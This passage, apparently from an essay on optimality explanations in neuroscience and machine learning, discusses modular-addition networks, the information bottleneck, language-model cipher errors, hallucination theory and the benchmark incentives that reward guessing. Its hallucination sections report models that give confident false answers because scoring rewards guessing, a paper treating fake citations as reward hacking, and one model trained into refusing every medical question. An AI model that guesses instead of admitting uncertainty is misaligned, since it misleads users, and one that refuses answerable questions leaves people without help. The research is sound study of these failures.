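$$\text{Clock: } \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It lowers the right answer's score when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. With $p = 5$ and frequency 1, the pair 3 and 4 gives the right answer a score of 0.809, but 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 5, give it only 0.309. Frequency 2 reverses these scores, so using both frequencies compensates.

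Zhong and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network, which got 33 per cent of answers right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

The architecture affected which algorithm a network learned. The Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer's attention mechanism can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced the attention mechanism with a fixed average, networks switched fairly sharply from the Clock to the Pizza. Wider networks switched while more of the attention mechanism was still in place.

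Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. But the test for circles was strict, and a network that blended several frequencies could fail it while still using waves.

### One algorithm or several

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers argue that these differences are superficial. McCracken and colleagues compare all the known solutions with the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8, because no other number below 15 leaves both remainders. Similarly, neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets of possible answers,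 and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. A prime modulus has no smaller factors except 1, so the sets are only approximate. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly. This supports the comparison, since nothing in the Clock or Pizza formula favours those frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, including Clocks and Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the signals entering each group. The signals formed the filled disc expected from a Pizza, both in networks with a working attention mechanism and in those without one. They found the disc even in a trained network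 that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Across hundreds of networks, the difference between the two architectures was small but statistically significant.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the formula for the final scores can stay, but step 2 needs correcting. The network would add the waves for $a$ and $b$ before they reach the hidden layer, and the hidden layer would then have to compute the products. They also found a design that differs more, in which the network keeps its two inputs separate instead of adding them. Its signals lie on a torus, and the disc is a flattened version of this torus.

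As with divisive normalisation, whether there is one algorithm or several depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The general template explains why so many networks resemble one another, but explaining why a particular network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle requires the Pizza formula. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about the margin does not settle whether there is one algorithm or several, because it covers a network with squaring units and no attention mechanism.

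### A principle that failed

Margin maximisation succeeded for modular addition because researchers could state the objective, derive the best weights and compare them with trained ones. The *information bottleneck* theory was a more ambitious attempt to explain deep networks by an optimum, and it did not hold up as well. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that each layer seeks the best trade-off between compressing the input and predicting the answer. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the right answer and $T$ the layer's activity, the objective is to minimise

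$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters. For example, a layer that distinguishes cats from dogs should keep what is relevant to that choice and discard details such as the colour of a sofa in the background.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the first, the network quickly learns to fit its training data. In the second, random variation in the training steps gradually removes information about the input while the error stays low. They held that this compression enables deep networks to generalise, or do well on new data. If they are right, one principle would explain why networks trained on different tasks generalise.

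In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase appeared in networks whose units level off at a minimum and a maximum, but usually not in ReLU networks, which generalised well without it. They argued that the apparent compression came from the levelling off.

For example, suppose a unit receives the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, multiplies them by a weight and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the responses are −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. If a researcher estimates information by sorting the responses into bins 0.25 wide, each response falls into its own bin, and the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 3, the responses bunch up near −1 and 1 and fill only two bins, so the estimate falls to 1 bit. The four responses still differ, so the apparent loss of information comes from the binning. A ReLU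 unit gives an estimate of 1.5 bits with either weight, because its positive responses move further apart as the weight grows.

The problem is more general than the choice of bins. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) objects that mutual information between continuous variables is generally ill-defined, so it may make no sense to ask how much of it a hidden layer contains. In a network without noise, a layer that responds even slightly differently to every input has technically lost no information about the input.

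Later work has not restored the original claim. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists evidence that networks can generalise without clear compression and can compress while generalising badly, which counts against a causal link between the two. It still credits the earlier theory with connecting machine learning to information theory and inspiring further research.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) is an attempt to repair the theory with a new measure based on *synergy*, the additional predictive power of inputs taken together rather than one at a time. Modular addition is an extreme case, because neither number alone gives any information about the answer, while the two together determine it. The paper reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard theory does not find them. But finding compression with a new measure does not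 show that compression produces generalisation. To test that, researchers could prevent this compression during training and see whether the network still did well on new data, much as Nanda and colleagues turned off weight decay and found that the late jump disappeared.

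## Language model errors explained from the training objective

Researchers were able to describe the mechanism of a network that adds modulo 113 in one formula. Large language models are far too big for such a complete account, but their basic training objective is simple and public. If an objective explains what a network does, we should be able to predict some of a model's errors from the objective alone, and to reduce those errors by changing the objective.

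### Predicting the next word

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's connection strengths to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A model lowers its loss by predicting a common falsehood just as it does by predicting a common fact.

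Developers then add other objectives. In instruction tuning, they train the model to respond in ways that people prefer. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the move from minimising prediction errors to maximising reward was a key step towards o1, OpenAI's 2024 model for solving problems step by step.

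### Ciphers and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) first set out a method for predicting a language model's errors from the problem it was trained to solve. They call the method teleological, from the Greek for "goal", and borrow it from the study of animals and people. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. A language model's problem is to predict the next word in internet text using a neural network.

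From this they predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is the same as maximising

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

In a task with one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other output, so the second should make no difference. But a trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly. Suppose it is decoding the last word of a sentence about building a bridge, and the letters favour "owl" over "own" by nine to one. If "own" is a thousand times more probable at that point in the sentence, the product favours "own" by 111 to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it carried out this calculation.

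Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, which shifts by 13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words to make less probable versions, and shuffled the result to make very improbable ones. They checked that the encoded texts were about equally improbable in all three sets, so that only the probability of the answers differed. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Other tasks showed the same pattern.

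| Task for GPT-4 | Correct when the answer is probable | Correct when it is improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |

The errors are better evidence than the averages. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, the models restored the plausible word more often than they correctly decoded the implausible one. In one case, GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own". With rarer shifts, where the network had learned less about the cipher, its output was sometimes a famous quotation unrelated to the input, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts this when the first factor carries almost no information.

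McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. In a test with shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, the shift Julius Caesar used, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. The difficulty of counting through the alphabet cannot explain why the score for a shift of 2 was so far below the other two. Sorting tasks provided a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80 per cent on alphabetical sorting and 32 per cent on reverse alphabetical sorting. Ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending and 80 per cent on descending.

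The method predicts which of two cases will be harder, but not by how much, and it can get the order wrong. Rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in McCoy and colleagues' sample of web pages, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. They may be right, but revising the assumed training text after seeing the result allows the same freedom as a biologist has when revising the assumed objective. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the parallel, citing Gould and Lewontin's critique and accepting that goals will not explain every property of a language model.

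Almost any system that learns from examples does better with more of them, so a network trained only to decode ciphers would presumably also do better on the common shifts. Worse performance on improbable answers depends more closely on next-word prediction, because training on ordinary text gives a network a strong expectation of what sentences look like.

### A model trained to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a chain of thought, a series of steps, before answering. If next-word prediction causes the errors, adding a second objective should reduce them without necessarily removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1 decoded 92 per cent of sentences in the most probable group and 47 per cent in the least probable. It also tended to write longer chains of thought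 when the answer was improbable.

The effect of task rarity on accuracy nearly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 3 per cent of the time, while o1 did so 99.9 per cent of the time. But scores so close to 100 per cent can hide a difference between rare and common tasks, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost the same.

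These percentages don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. Many of those models can write and run a program that shifts the letters back, which works equally well whether or not the original text makes sense. McCoy and colleagues had suggested this use of programs as one way to avoid the problem. Researchers are still studying the underlying bias. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks models which shift produced a coded text when the text contains no meaningful evidence for any particular answer. The model's choice then reflects its baseline preference, which corresponds to the second factor in Bayes' rule.

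### Errors as misclassified statements

Language models can make errors when the right answer is improbable or when they have never learned it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain them first in terms of next-word prediction and then in terms of the training that follows.

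The first stage links writing statements to judging them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which contains no errors, and half are drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

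$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. The term $\delta$ measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The proof is short. The model can misclassify a statement in two ways.

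1. It can accept a false one. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above $1/|E|$, so a model that accepts a tenth of all falsehoods must write falsehoods at least a tenth of the time.
2. It can reject a true one. If rejected statements make up a fifth of the training text, a calibrated model must also give a fifth of its probability to statements it rejects. The true ones among them can absorb only a little, at most $1/|E|$ each, and the rest has to fall on false ones.

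An unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misclassifies the half of the test that is true. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 99.73 per cent, which is also the actual error rate when dates are picked at random.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound on errors allows this because the model's calibration discrepancy, $\delta$, is 1 if the training text always gives the date. Training on next-word prediction reduces $\delta$ towards zero. If a model gives too much probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability down lowers its loss, so training that reaches a minimum removes the discrepancy. The errors therefore follow from the objective and the calibration it produces.

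This explanation does not depend on how the network works inside, or even on its being a neural network, but that generality requires idealisations. The proof assumes that training text contains no errors, whereas real text contains many, which should lead the model to make more. It also treats every falsehood as equally bad. The result applies only to the model that next-word prediction produces. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it decline everything else.

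### Facts that appear once

To use the bound, we need to know how many statements a model will misclassify. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If two of the first ten birds you see belong to species you have seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appear, and a model can only guess at those.

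Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or the option of declining to answer. In the newer version, with $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts seen once, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, no lower than

$$s - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

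where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise it by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The other terms can make that too high. For a calibrated model and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8 per cent, and it rises to 18 per cent with a hundred million. They also prove that some calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows, so the estimate is close to the best possible one for facts of this kind.

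*Innovation* (2026) objects that the earlier framework has no notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from false ones, but it connects them to the training text only by assuming that the text contains no errors.

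Some errors need a different explanation. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the fact is not obscure. Many models receive the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters, and a related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer, 1. The general bound still holds, because a model that represents a problem badly will misclassify statements about it. But someone had to look at how the model takes in text to identify poor representation as the cause.

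### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which could teach a model to admit uncertainty, often teaches it to guess instead, because developers want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

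Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing pays only above 75 per cent confidence. (The paper prints a cost of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering, with declining worth 0.

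| Confidence | No cost | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose that the main benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions.

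The arithmetic is certain, but the claim about developers is a hypothesis about what companies optimise. A benchmark score affects a network only if somebody trains it with similar scoring or uses the scores to choose between models.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the same diagnosis, that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. In September, on an earlier version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

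All these models began with next-word prediction, so differences this large suggest that later training matters a great deal, as the incentive argument requires. The hallucination rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis reports that it was 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and lower for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points between two versions of Gemini. Such drops would be hard to explain if hallucination came from next-word prediction alone. But the models also differ in size, data and design, and we cannot tell from the scores which change in training, if any, altered the incentive to guess.

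The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing. A well-calibrated model that is 80 per cent sure of every answer will get 20 questions in 100 wrong and decline none. Its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, even though every answer was worth giving with a one-point penalty for errors. Something like this may apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which has the benchmark's highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones). At its highest setting, it gets 79 per cent of questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12 per cent wrong and fails to give a full answer to the other 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57 per cent, although it is right about 87 per cent of the time when it answers. A model that knows little can have a low rate by declining most questions, as the small LFM3-1.7B does with a rate of 8 per cent.

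Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In its main index of model ability, Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and the avoidance of hallucination a separate 5 per cent. This still creates an odd incentive, because a model can lower its combined score by learning a fact. Suppose a model gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and declines 9 questions. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the accuracy part rises from 7.9 to 8.0, but the hallucination part falls from 2.14 to 2.00, because the 12 wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

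A test of this explanation must separate a model's incentive to guess from its lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. Its pre-registered design compares requests about obscure but real items with requests that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The paper presents its experiment as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

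### Changing the reward

*TruthRL* (2025) tested this explanation more directly by keeping the model and changing the scoring. It used a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question several times and training strengthens the responses that score above the group's average. The model almost stopped saying "I don't know" when that scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, but kept saying it at a meaningful rate when it scored 0.

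*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions in steps. As the reward rose, both models tested declined more questions and made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell somewhat. At a reward of 0.3, one model declined 41 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained with a reward that favoured admitting uncertainty over being wrong declined 55 per cent of one set of questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

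These experiments support the incentive argument much more strongly than the benchmark does, because the researchers changed the objective and the networks' behaviour changed with it. They did this without knowing how the networks represent uncertainty. The last result shows that the network contains some signal of when it is likely to be wrong, since otherwise it could not decline the right questions. The reward explains why the network acts on that signal, but not why the signal is there.

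Training did not always reach the behaviour that would score best. The other model in the medical experiment declined every question when declining earned a reward of 0.3, although it had answered about half of them correctly when declining carried a penalty of 0.5. It would have scored higher if it had kept answering the questions it was surest of. On open-ended questions, the same method failed in the opposite way, because the models so rarely said "I don't know" at the start that training had almost nothing to strengthen.

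*KARL* (2026) traces the first kind of failure to the way training compares responses. Early in training, the model gives only wrong answers and refusals to many questions. If three responses are wrong (−1 each) and one declines (0), the average score is −0.75, so declining scores above average and training strengthens it. This happens on every such question, including ones the model could have learned to answer. Once the model declines every time, all its responses score the same, which gives training no signal to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives similar failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

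One remedy is to give a smaller reward for declining questions that the model can often answer. In simplified form, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for declining at $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. At $p = 0.8$, declining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average, while at $p = 0.3$ declining earns more. The method also adds a penalty, adjusted during training, to stop the model from learning to decline every question.

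## Whether the explanations in these cases are non-causal

Most of the eight cases combine causal and mathematical facts, in different proportions. Changing a language model's reward changes how often it guesses, which looks like ordinary cause and effect. But the number of pairs that 15 cells can form is a mathematical fact that no experiment could change.

| Case | Objective | What does most of the explaining | Is the mechanism known? | Did the account predict anything new? |
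|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes | Signal many conditions with little energy | Measured cost of active and resting cells | Partly | Not yet; comparing brain areas would test it |
| Simple cells | Disputed: low uncertainty or sparse activity | A theorem, or the measured statistics of images | Partly | Little; most models came after the measurements |
| Normalisation | Several, including less redundancy | Measured statistics of natural signals | Largely in the fly; disputed in visual cortex | Yes, responses to new odours, though from the equation and not the objective |
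| Wiring | Short nerve fibres | Measured connections and lengths | Poorly | Yes, that some motor neurons sense movement |
| Grid cells | Few cells for a given precision | A theorem about packing circles | Good models, partly confirmed | Yes, a regular lattice in three dimensions, which recordings did not find |
| Visual cortex and trained networks | Recognise objects | History: training, and presumed evolution | Partly | Yes, responses to new images |
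| Modular addition | Largest margin for weights of limited size | A theorem | Almost completely | Yes, the margin that training approaches |
| Language model errors | Predict the next token, then earn reward | History: training | Mostly not | Yes, more errors when the right answer is improbable |

Only the explanations of grid cells and modular addition depend mainly on a theorem, though one of the rival accounts of simple cells does too. Modular addition is a good test for each philosophical position because it is the only case with a theorem, a nearly complete mechanism and a history that researchers can observe.

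### Trade-offs instead of causes

Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models explain by structural relations, above all trade-offs, and need not represent any causes accurately. One example is the biologist Geoffrey Parker's study of why dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. A male who continues for longer fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his next mating. Searching for females and guarding them afterwards takes another 156 minutes. If $E(c)$ is the number of eggs he fertilises in $c$ minutes of copulation, the best time is the one that maximises

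$$\frac{E(c)}{156 + c},$$

the number of eggs per minute of the whole cycle. With the curve that Parker measured, this is 41 minutes.

Rice gives several reasons for calling the trade-off non-causal. The model describes no process that unfolds over time, since 41 minutes is a point on a curve. It seems odd to say that a relation between two averages causes anything. Nobody could alter the trade-off on its own, because that would mean changing the principle that time spent on one task cannot be spent on another. These models also make deliberately false assumptions, such as an infinitely large population, which removes the effects of chance.

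The argument about altering the trade-off is only half right. Nobody can remove the limit on time, but the 156 minutes depend partly on how hard females are to find, and an experimenter could add females. Suppose $E(c)$ is proportional to $1 - e^{-c/15.8}$, which has the right general shape and also gives a best time of 41 minutes. Halving the 156 minutes to 78 would then reduce the best time to 33 minutes. The trade-off therefore depends on both arithmetic and biology, as does the energy a neural code uses.

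Lange would not accept Rice's argument either, although he too believes in non-causal explanations. He thinks an explanation can leave out the details of a causal history and still be causal. He counts an explanation as non-causal only if the explanatory facts are more necessary than ordinary causal laws, and the shape of Parker's curve is not more necessary than those laws.

Rice has a better argument from generality. In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage disappears. If a son costs his parents $C_1$ in resources and a daughter costs $C_2$, the stable share of sons is

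$$\frac{C_2}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, half of the offspring are sons, and if sons take twice as much, a third are sons. A population can reach the same ratio from many different starting ratios. Even an accurate history of one species would not show this. Similarly, networks trained on modular addition from different random weights learn different frequencies but still use waves.

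The worm's wiring fits Rice's account less well. Rice accepts that showing a strategy to be the best is not enough to explain it, and that a model also needs an assumption about why the system should reach the optimum. But the account requires only that the system behave *as if* it were optimising. Either selection for short wiring or tension in the nerve fibres would meet this condition. If long fibres were no disadvantage to the worm, selection would no longer keep them short, whereas tension would still pull the cell bodies to the same places. We therefore need to know the cause to answer this what-if question.

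### Selection, learning and training as causes

According to the etiological reply, an optimality explanation is causal because selection, learning or training produces the feature, and identifying the optimum only shows where that process leads. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends a causal reading of this kind with the example of a ball released at the rim of a basin. We can explain why the ball ends up at the bottom without knowing its path, because every path from the rim leads there. Strevens still counts this as information about causes, since it places the actual path in a large class of possible ones.

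Rice replies that if this gave the explanation its power, adding the ball's exact path should improve it. But part of what we wanted to learn is that the path made no difference. A defender of the causal reading can accept this and point out that gravity did make a difference. The shape of the basin determines where the ball stops, but without gravity the ball would have stayed on the rim.

This reply is strongest when a process fails to reach its optimum. For example, one language model learned to decline every medical question, which was not the best strategy for its reward. The course of training may explain this behaviour, but the optimal strategy cannot. Similarly, a network that adds modulo 113 uses frequency 14 rather than 28, and only its history can explain why.

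But a record of every step in that network's training would show how its weights turned into waves without showing that no other weights of the same size could have a larger margin. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues proves this for the networks it covers. Someone giving the etiological reply can treat the theorem as a description of the basin. That seems right, but they must then accept that a mathematical fact about the basin helps to explain the outcome without being one of its causes.

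For brains, the reply is only as strong as the evidence about their history. This limitation matters especially if Thompson is right that the deep learning approach to neuroscience is mainly etiological.

### Efficiency as part of the mechanism

In *Efficient Mechanisms*, Fuentes (2023) rejects the choice between explaining a system by its efficiency and explaining it by its mechanism. Fuentes builds on Wajnerman Paz's point that nobody can judge whether a brain's strategy is the best without knowing which strategy it uses. A description of the mechanism explains how a system performs a task, and efficiency explains why it does so that way. Fuentes treats these as two aspects of one mechanistic explanation, whereas Chirimuuta treats them as separate kinds of explanation.

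To combine them, Fuentes uses the idea of a *teleological function*, or what something is for. The heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a noise, although it does both. On an account that Fuentes adopts from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, a part of an organism has a function if it regularly contributes to one of the organism's goals, such as survival. This leaves out the part's evolutionary history, which biologists often don't know. Fuentes then defines an efficient mechanism by two conditions:

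1. It performs a task as regularly as the larger system requires.
2. It does so by a strategy that optimises the resources it uses, the quality of its performance, or a trade-off between them.

Many computing devices meet only the first condition. A logic gate made from vacuum tubes computes, but uses more energy and time than one made from transistors. Fuentes thinks that the brain's computing mechanisms probably meet both conditions. Some standards for judging this don't depend on what any investigator would like to find. Information theory, for example, sets a maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors.

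The account can also include facts about an animal's surroundings. The vision scientist David Marr studied how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. The brain's calculation works only because each point in one image corresponds to only one point in the other and most surfaces are smooth. The philosophers Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel treat explanations that cite such facts as a different kind of why-explanation. Fuentes replies that these facts are constraints on any optimisation, as gravity is for an engineer who wants to launch a satellite with the least fuel.

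The fly's sense of smell suits this approach. Researchers know that inhibition carries out the division, and simulations show that division helps to tell odours apart. Even here, they have shown only that division is useful, not that it is the best strategy. The macaque's cortex is a harder case, because a computer search found layouts with much less wire. Fuentes allows for strategies that are only nearly optimal, but it is doubtful that this layout qualifies. Yet short wiring seems to explain something about the cortex, since its layout uses less wire than any of the random ones. An explanation by efficiency should therefore allow for degrees of optimality, as Młynarski's statistical method does.

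Fuentes also takes the brain's efficiency as given. That is enough to describe an efficient mechanism, but not to explain why it is efficient or to tell whether selection or tension produced the efficiency in the worm.

Placing efficiency inside a mechanistic explanation does not make every part of it causal. A full account of grid cells could describe the circuit and still need the packing theorem to show why other lattices would take more cells. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024) compare several philosophers' accounts of computational explanation and similarly argue that many of them, but not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanation.

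### One test for both kinds of explanation

Jansson and Saatsi pointed out that the strawberry example answers a what-if question. They hold that causal and non-causal explanations both work by answering such questions. Their account doesn't need Chirimuuta's counterpossibles.

We can still ask whether anyone could make the change that each what-if question describes. In four of the cases, some of these changes are possible and others are not.

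| Case | A change that someone could make | A change that nobody could make |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes | Restrict an animal's food, so that its synapses use less energy | Get fewer than 105 pairs from 15 cells |
| Grid cells | Let the animal climb or fly | Pack equal circles more densely on a square lattice than on a triangular one |
| Modular addition | Remove the penalty on large weights | Exceed the maximum margin with weights of the same size |
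| Language model errors | Take away points for wrong answers | Make a free guess with some chance of success worth nothing on average |

Researchers have made all the changes in the middle column and observed the results. The changes in the last column would require different mathematics. Each explanation relies on both causal and mathematical dependences, in different proportions, so we can't simply classify it as causal or non-causal. The energy a code uses depends mostly on physiology, while the advantage of a triangular lattice over a square one follows from geometry once we require neighbouring fields to be a certain distance apart.

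This is an attractive way to divide up the explanations, but what-if questions often have answers in both directions, while explanations usually work in only one direction.

### Which way an explanation runs

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can calculate either length from the other, but only the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Craver and Povich argue that Lange's mathematical explanations have the same problem, and that mathematics cannot resolve it because an equation does not show which quantity explains the other.

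They show this by reversing Lange's examples, as with the mother whose success in sharing rules out 23 strawberries. If she has tried every way of sharing them and failed, she cannot have had 24, but her failure doesn't explain how many she had, whereas the number she picked or bought might. Another of Lange's examples is the trefoil knot, a simple knot in a closed loop that no amount of pulling can undo. If Terry has untied a shoelace, it did not contain a trefoil knot, but the explanation is how he tied it.

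Lange has replied that, in a genuine mathematical explanation, the physical fact is part of what we understand the task to be. For example, having 23 strawberries is part of the task that the mother attempted. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) finds this reply unsatisfactory because the crucial notion of what we understand to be part of the task remains unclear. Craver and Povich had already shown how hard this notion is to apply. If we ask why there is no trefoil knot in *the shoelace that Terry untied*, the untying seems to be part of what we are asking about.

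The inference in an optimality explanation can also be reversed. A physiologist who trusted Laughlin's theory of the fly's eye could measure a fly's response curve and work out how common each contrast is in the woods where it lives. But the fly's eye does not explain why the woods have those contrasts.

Jansson and Saatsi answer that the explanatory facts should determine the outcome but usually cannot be inferred from it. Grid cells seem to support this, since we cannot infer from their triangular lattice which of its possible objectives is the right one.

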